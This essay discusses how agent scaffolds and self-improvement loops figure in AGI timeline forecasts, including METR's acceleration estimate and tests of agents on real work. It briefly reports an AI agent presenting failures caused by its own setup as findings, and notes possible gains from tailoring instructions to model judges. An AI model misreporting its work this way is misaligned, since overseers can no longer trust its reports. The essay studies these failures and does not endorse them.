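Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, but their experiments cover only the first half of the cycle, because they didn't train a new model on the agents' runs. They had agents revise written instructions for dividing up work on 30 machine-learning projects. After a few revisions, Claude models at high reasoning effort beat the same models at stronger settings, at up to 60% lower cost. Language models judged the results both during the revisions and at the end, so part of the improvement may come from tailoring the instructions to such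 judges.

Other systems do change the weights. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to solve tasks and edit its scaffold, without a stronger model proposing the edits. Its results on text classification were comparable to Meta-Harness's. *Harness-S* (2026) runs a model in several related scaffolds, finds tasks that it solves in one of them but not in the main one, and trains the model on those successes. The procedure for improving the model doesn't itself improve, because the set of scaffolds, the checker and the training method stay fixed.

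Scaffolds that solve new tasks are especially useful for this kind of training, but the model may keep only part of the benefit, as in the tree-search experiment with Qwen3-1.7B.

The same inequality applies to the larger loop, but both sides change. A better model could raise A far more than a better scaffold does, but each round also includes a training run, which costs much more than editing a few files. If AI systems also take over research on training methods, as forecasts of automated AI research assume, scaffolds will be only one of the things they improve.

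## How soon do forecasters now expect general AI, and what part does scaffolding play?

In 2023, people mostly discussed scaffolding as something to add to an existing model such as GPT-4. Later forecasters counted it as one of several sources of progress. The most detailed forecasts from 2026 don't estimate its contribution separately, because they rely on measurements of models and scaffolds combined.

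### Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling"

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student. He expected another jump of about that size by 2027, based on three trends.

Aschenbrenner estimated growth rates for two of the trends. Training compute was growing about threefold a year, or half an order of magnitude, and better algorithms were contributing an equal gain. Together, they would multiply effective compute by ten each year (10^0.5 × 10^0.5), and by 10,000 in four years. Effective compute is the compute a developer would need to get the same result with the old algorithms. In the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he projected a thousandfold to millionfold increase in effective compute.

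The third trend is unhobbling, which means removing limitations that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Scaffolding was only one of the methods he listed, several of which involve training. He also included human feedback in training, step-by-step reasoning, tools and longer context windows. For the years up to 2027, he expected gains from long-term memory, tool use and letting models compute for longer before answering.

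According to *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*, Aschenbrenner tried to express all three trends in effective compute. This is the same idea as Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain, and it gives a rough sense of how much a scaffold might matter to a forecast. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, an enhancement equivalent to five times the training compute saves about eight months (log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7 years), and one equivalent to 20 times saves about 16 months. But most of the gains in Davidson's study applied only to particular tasks, so they would not bring general AI forward by that much.

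The projection to 2027 counts unhobbling as an addition to the growth in effective compute, but gives it no rate of its own. Unhobbling was supposed to turn chatbots into agents, and eventually produce a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could use like a new colleague. The step from chatbot to worker was therefore the least quantified part of the forecast. One online critic called the claims about unhobbling completely unrigorous, and thought the graphs were more like sketches than data.

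Aschenbrenner was right that chatbots would become useful agents, and his deadline for AGI hasn't passed. But much of that change came from training models to reason and use tools. This supports his broad category of unhobbling more than it supports scaffolding in particular.

### Cotton-Barratt's two routes

Unlike Aschenbrenner, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt considered the gains from training models to predict human writing separately from the gains from other techniques. He argued that a model trained only to predict human writing learns to imitate human abilities, so its progress should slow down near the best human performance, and it would be a mistake to extend the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far beyond that. Going further would require another technique, either fine-tuning or scaffolding. He thought either might eventually lead to strong superintelligence, unless another kind of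 AI replaced language models first.

He compared fine-tuning to on-the-job training and scaffolding to a good management structure. Scaffolding helps because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. For example, even a very good model probably couldn't immediately give the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one. A scaffold can break such a problem into steps and give the model the information it needs for each one.

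Cotton-Barratt expected developers to use both techniques. He thought it implausible, at least in the short term, that a trivial scaffold would do about as well as any other. The strongest models now come close to doing as well with a trivial scaffold on standard bug fixes, though elaborate scaffolds still help them write whole programs. He also preferred agents that get their ability to act from scaffolding, because people can read the steps. But he acknowledged that Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* was a problem for this preference, since methods that rely on human design have often lost to those that rely on more computation.

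He considered the timing "pretty unclear", so his analysis doesn't give a date. It does suggest that forecasters should estimate two rates of progress, one for training and one for scaffolds. Separating the two has become harder since developers began training models inside scaffolds. In early 2025 some forecasters still listed agent scaffolding as a separate driver of progress, alongside larger models, reasoning training and longer thinking time. But they extended METR's time-horizon trend, which includes the effects of all four, to predict that agents might complete projects lasting several weeks by 2028.

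### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo. Its scenario *AI 2027* described AI systems automating AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the period of rapid automation would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the 65% estimate to about 75%.

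The group also has a mathematical model that estimates how much effective compute certain milestones would take. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

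The model originally used METR's time horizons to determine how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two serious problems with this. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how sharply the trend should bend upwards, which can change the forecast date enormously.

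They therefore added other methods. Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double, and extend that trend. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, they would be twice as fast after one doubling, three times as fast after two, and five times as fast after three.

### The November 2026 forecast

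On 10 November 2026, the group moved its forecast sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development a good deal. They define this as the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the forecaster in the group who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029.

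The paper also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is closer to general AI, though it is more demanding than most definitions of AGI.

Their most important evidence was a METR report on Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the forecast, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It found that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15, on an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR's best estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

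If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made progress

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times as fast. Lifland and colleagues use this figure of 1.7, and calculate that it puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November. They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in several ways:

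| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
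| The group's full model, keeping only runs that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. The full model gives a later date if its runs must also match an estimated AI speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, because recent growth then looks less steep.

These methods are not independent evidence, because several rely on the same METR estimate or on reports from the same company. The METR estimate is also uncertain. Under other assumptions about how hard the benchmark questions were, METR calculated an acceleration of between 1.1 and 2.9. If AI supplied 80% of the acceleration in each case, the AI speedup would be between about 1.1 and 2.5, and the low end would barely change the earlier forecast. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They acknowledge that the modelling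 may contain mistakes, but think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

None of the methods they summarise estimates the contribution of scaffolds separately. The benchmark scores come from models running in scaffolds, and staff report how much faster they work with whatever coding agents they have. Either a better scaffold or a better model would raise these figures. Combining the two is reasonable for predicting a date, as long as together they keep improving at about their recent pace. The forecast would be too early if a large part of the recent gain came from one-time improvements to scaffolds, and too late if somebody discovered a much better scaffold.

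Others shortened their forecasts after the METR report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the reactions, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano predicts very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The review also covers many sceptics.

### Organisations as the bottleneck

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) on the same day as the AI Futures update. They agree that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued against treating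 AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

Their example is medicine. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation, so a scaffold that found ten times as many promising drugs would not shorten the trials. They don't treat this as a permanent obstacle, and want to study how to make testing faster.

The two groups disagree mainly about what follows from advanced AI. Kapoor and colleagues don't set a date for AGI, and both groups could be right if a company built a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and hospitals took another decade to change. They also disagree about AI's ability to do research. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and most tests of AI's ability to improve itself use tasks with checkable answers. When they had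 leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

An experiment by Epoch AI provides similar evidence. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best attempts produced only 15% of the improvement that the human technique did, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

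These results are compatible with METR's estimate, because agents could speed up research considerably by writing code and running experiments while people chose the ideas. But a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to choose good ideas too, so the 2027 forecast depends on that ability improving fast. Owen and Bye's early results compare the agents with only one human technique, which is too little to show how quickly the gap is closing.

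Kapoor and colleagues do not model scaffolds separately either. They plan to repeat their tests regularly with "improved models and scaffolds", so a better result could come from the model or the scaffold.

### Progress on real work

Tests on real jobs are probably more informative about general AI than tests on fixing bugs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test in which agents do freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a professional's. The 240 projects cover 23 fields. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

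In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 matched professionals on 41.3% of projects at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. In just over a year, the best agents have gone from failing at almost all of this work to matching professionals on a large minority of it.

We can't use that rise to measure how much scaffolds have improved, because both the models and the software around them changed between the two tests. Even the difference between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is evidence about the models alone only if both had the same scaffold and budget.

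In its October round of tests, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a list of requirements for each task and the standards that Epoch AI applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

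This doesn't mean that 65% of the work is ready for automation, because Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every result if a person had submitted it, and the agents may have met mostly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing such a small token budget that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and it presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart.

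In a February trial at Epoch AI, AI failed every task a researcher tried to hand over to it. But by October, the team had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch AI now partly automates that task.

In the November round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempts.

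A scaffold could probably prevent some of these failures. A short script could detect that 22% of runs had returned nothing and send the agent back to check its settings. It could also require several attempts. Choosing between those attempts would be harder. The models preferred their own output to better human work, so a reviewer based on the same model might approve the wrong version.

The scores do not show how much such changes would help, and the 17-point gap could come partly from the scaffolds. A matched comparison on these tasks would be expensive because people have to grade the work.

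### Is there still an overhang?

If current models could do far more with the right scaffold, forecasts based on past trends would miss it. Mowshowitz worried about this kind of unused capability, called an overhang, in 2023. Two participants in an online discussion argued about a later version of the idea in 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was one of the newest models.

One participant thought METR's experiments were a poor guide to what scaffolding could do, because METR specializes in evaluation, while companies such as Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, build agents commercially. The participant took the existence of these products as evidence that scaffolding helps. Evaluators who test models in weak scaffolds may also miss dangerous abilities and give false reassurance, but if they develop better scaffolds and publish the results, they help advance the technology they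 are worried about.

The other participant, who doubted that there was a large overhang, replied that METR had worked hard to improve its agents' scores on its own tests. Its agents had beaten many commercial scaffolds of the time, partly because some of these did worse on such tests than an extremely basic scaffold. But this work had gained METR little compared with waiting about six months for AI companies to improve their training. The participant took this as some evidence that even the best scaffold available three years later would not have changed METR's results drastically.

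The sceptic also pointed out that companies advertise benchmark scores when they release a model, but Cursor and Claude Code did not advertise scores on SWE-bench. Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on that benchmark with only a shell and 74% in a better setup. The sceptic doubted that any commercial scaffold could improve performance by more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

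The sceptic's evidence is good for the kind of task it covers. METR's tests are mostly self-contained technical problems with a clear measure of success, and its later comparison with Claude Code and Codex found no significant advantage for those products. But one team's low return shows only that the changes it tried didn't help much. It doesn't rule out a design nobody has thought of, and it is weaker evidence about month-long projects or large teams of agents. The sceptic accepted part of this, and had no strong view about the AI Village, an experiment in which agents pursue open-ended goals, but didn't think it was obvious even there that a scaffold from three years ahead would help more than a model from six months ahead.

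The popularity of commercial products is weaker evidence for an overhang. People may pay for Claude Code because it is fast, convenient and easy to supervise, even if it solves no more problems without human help than a simple loop does. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard jumped when it was switched to Claude Code, which is better evidence that a model can have a lot of hidden ability on a particular kind of task. However, Claude Code already existed, so the result doesn't show how much an entirely new design could add.

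The sceptic was more worried about a training overhang, meaning ability that further training could draw out of an existing model. Reasoning models had been a clear example, and this training was a much larger source of progress than better scaffolds. In 2023 GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA's hardest science questions. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into o1, which scored about 70%. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 probably cost only around $1 million.

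Even if there is a scaffold overhang, it might not change the date of AGI by much. Suppose agents' time horizons double every six months. A new scaffold that doubled them overnight would put progress six months ahead of the trend. To put it three years ahead, the scaffold would have to make horizons 64 times as long (2⁶) on all the tasks that matter for AGI. The effect could be larger if the scaffold also made agents much better at AI research, because they could then speed up the training of the next model.
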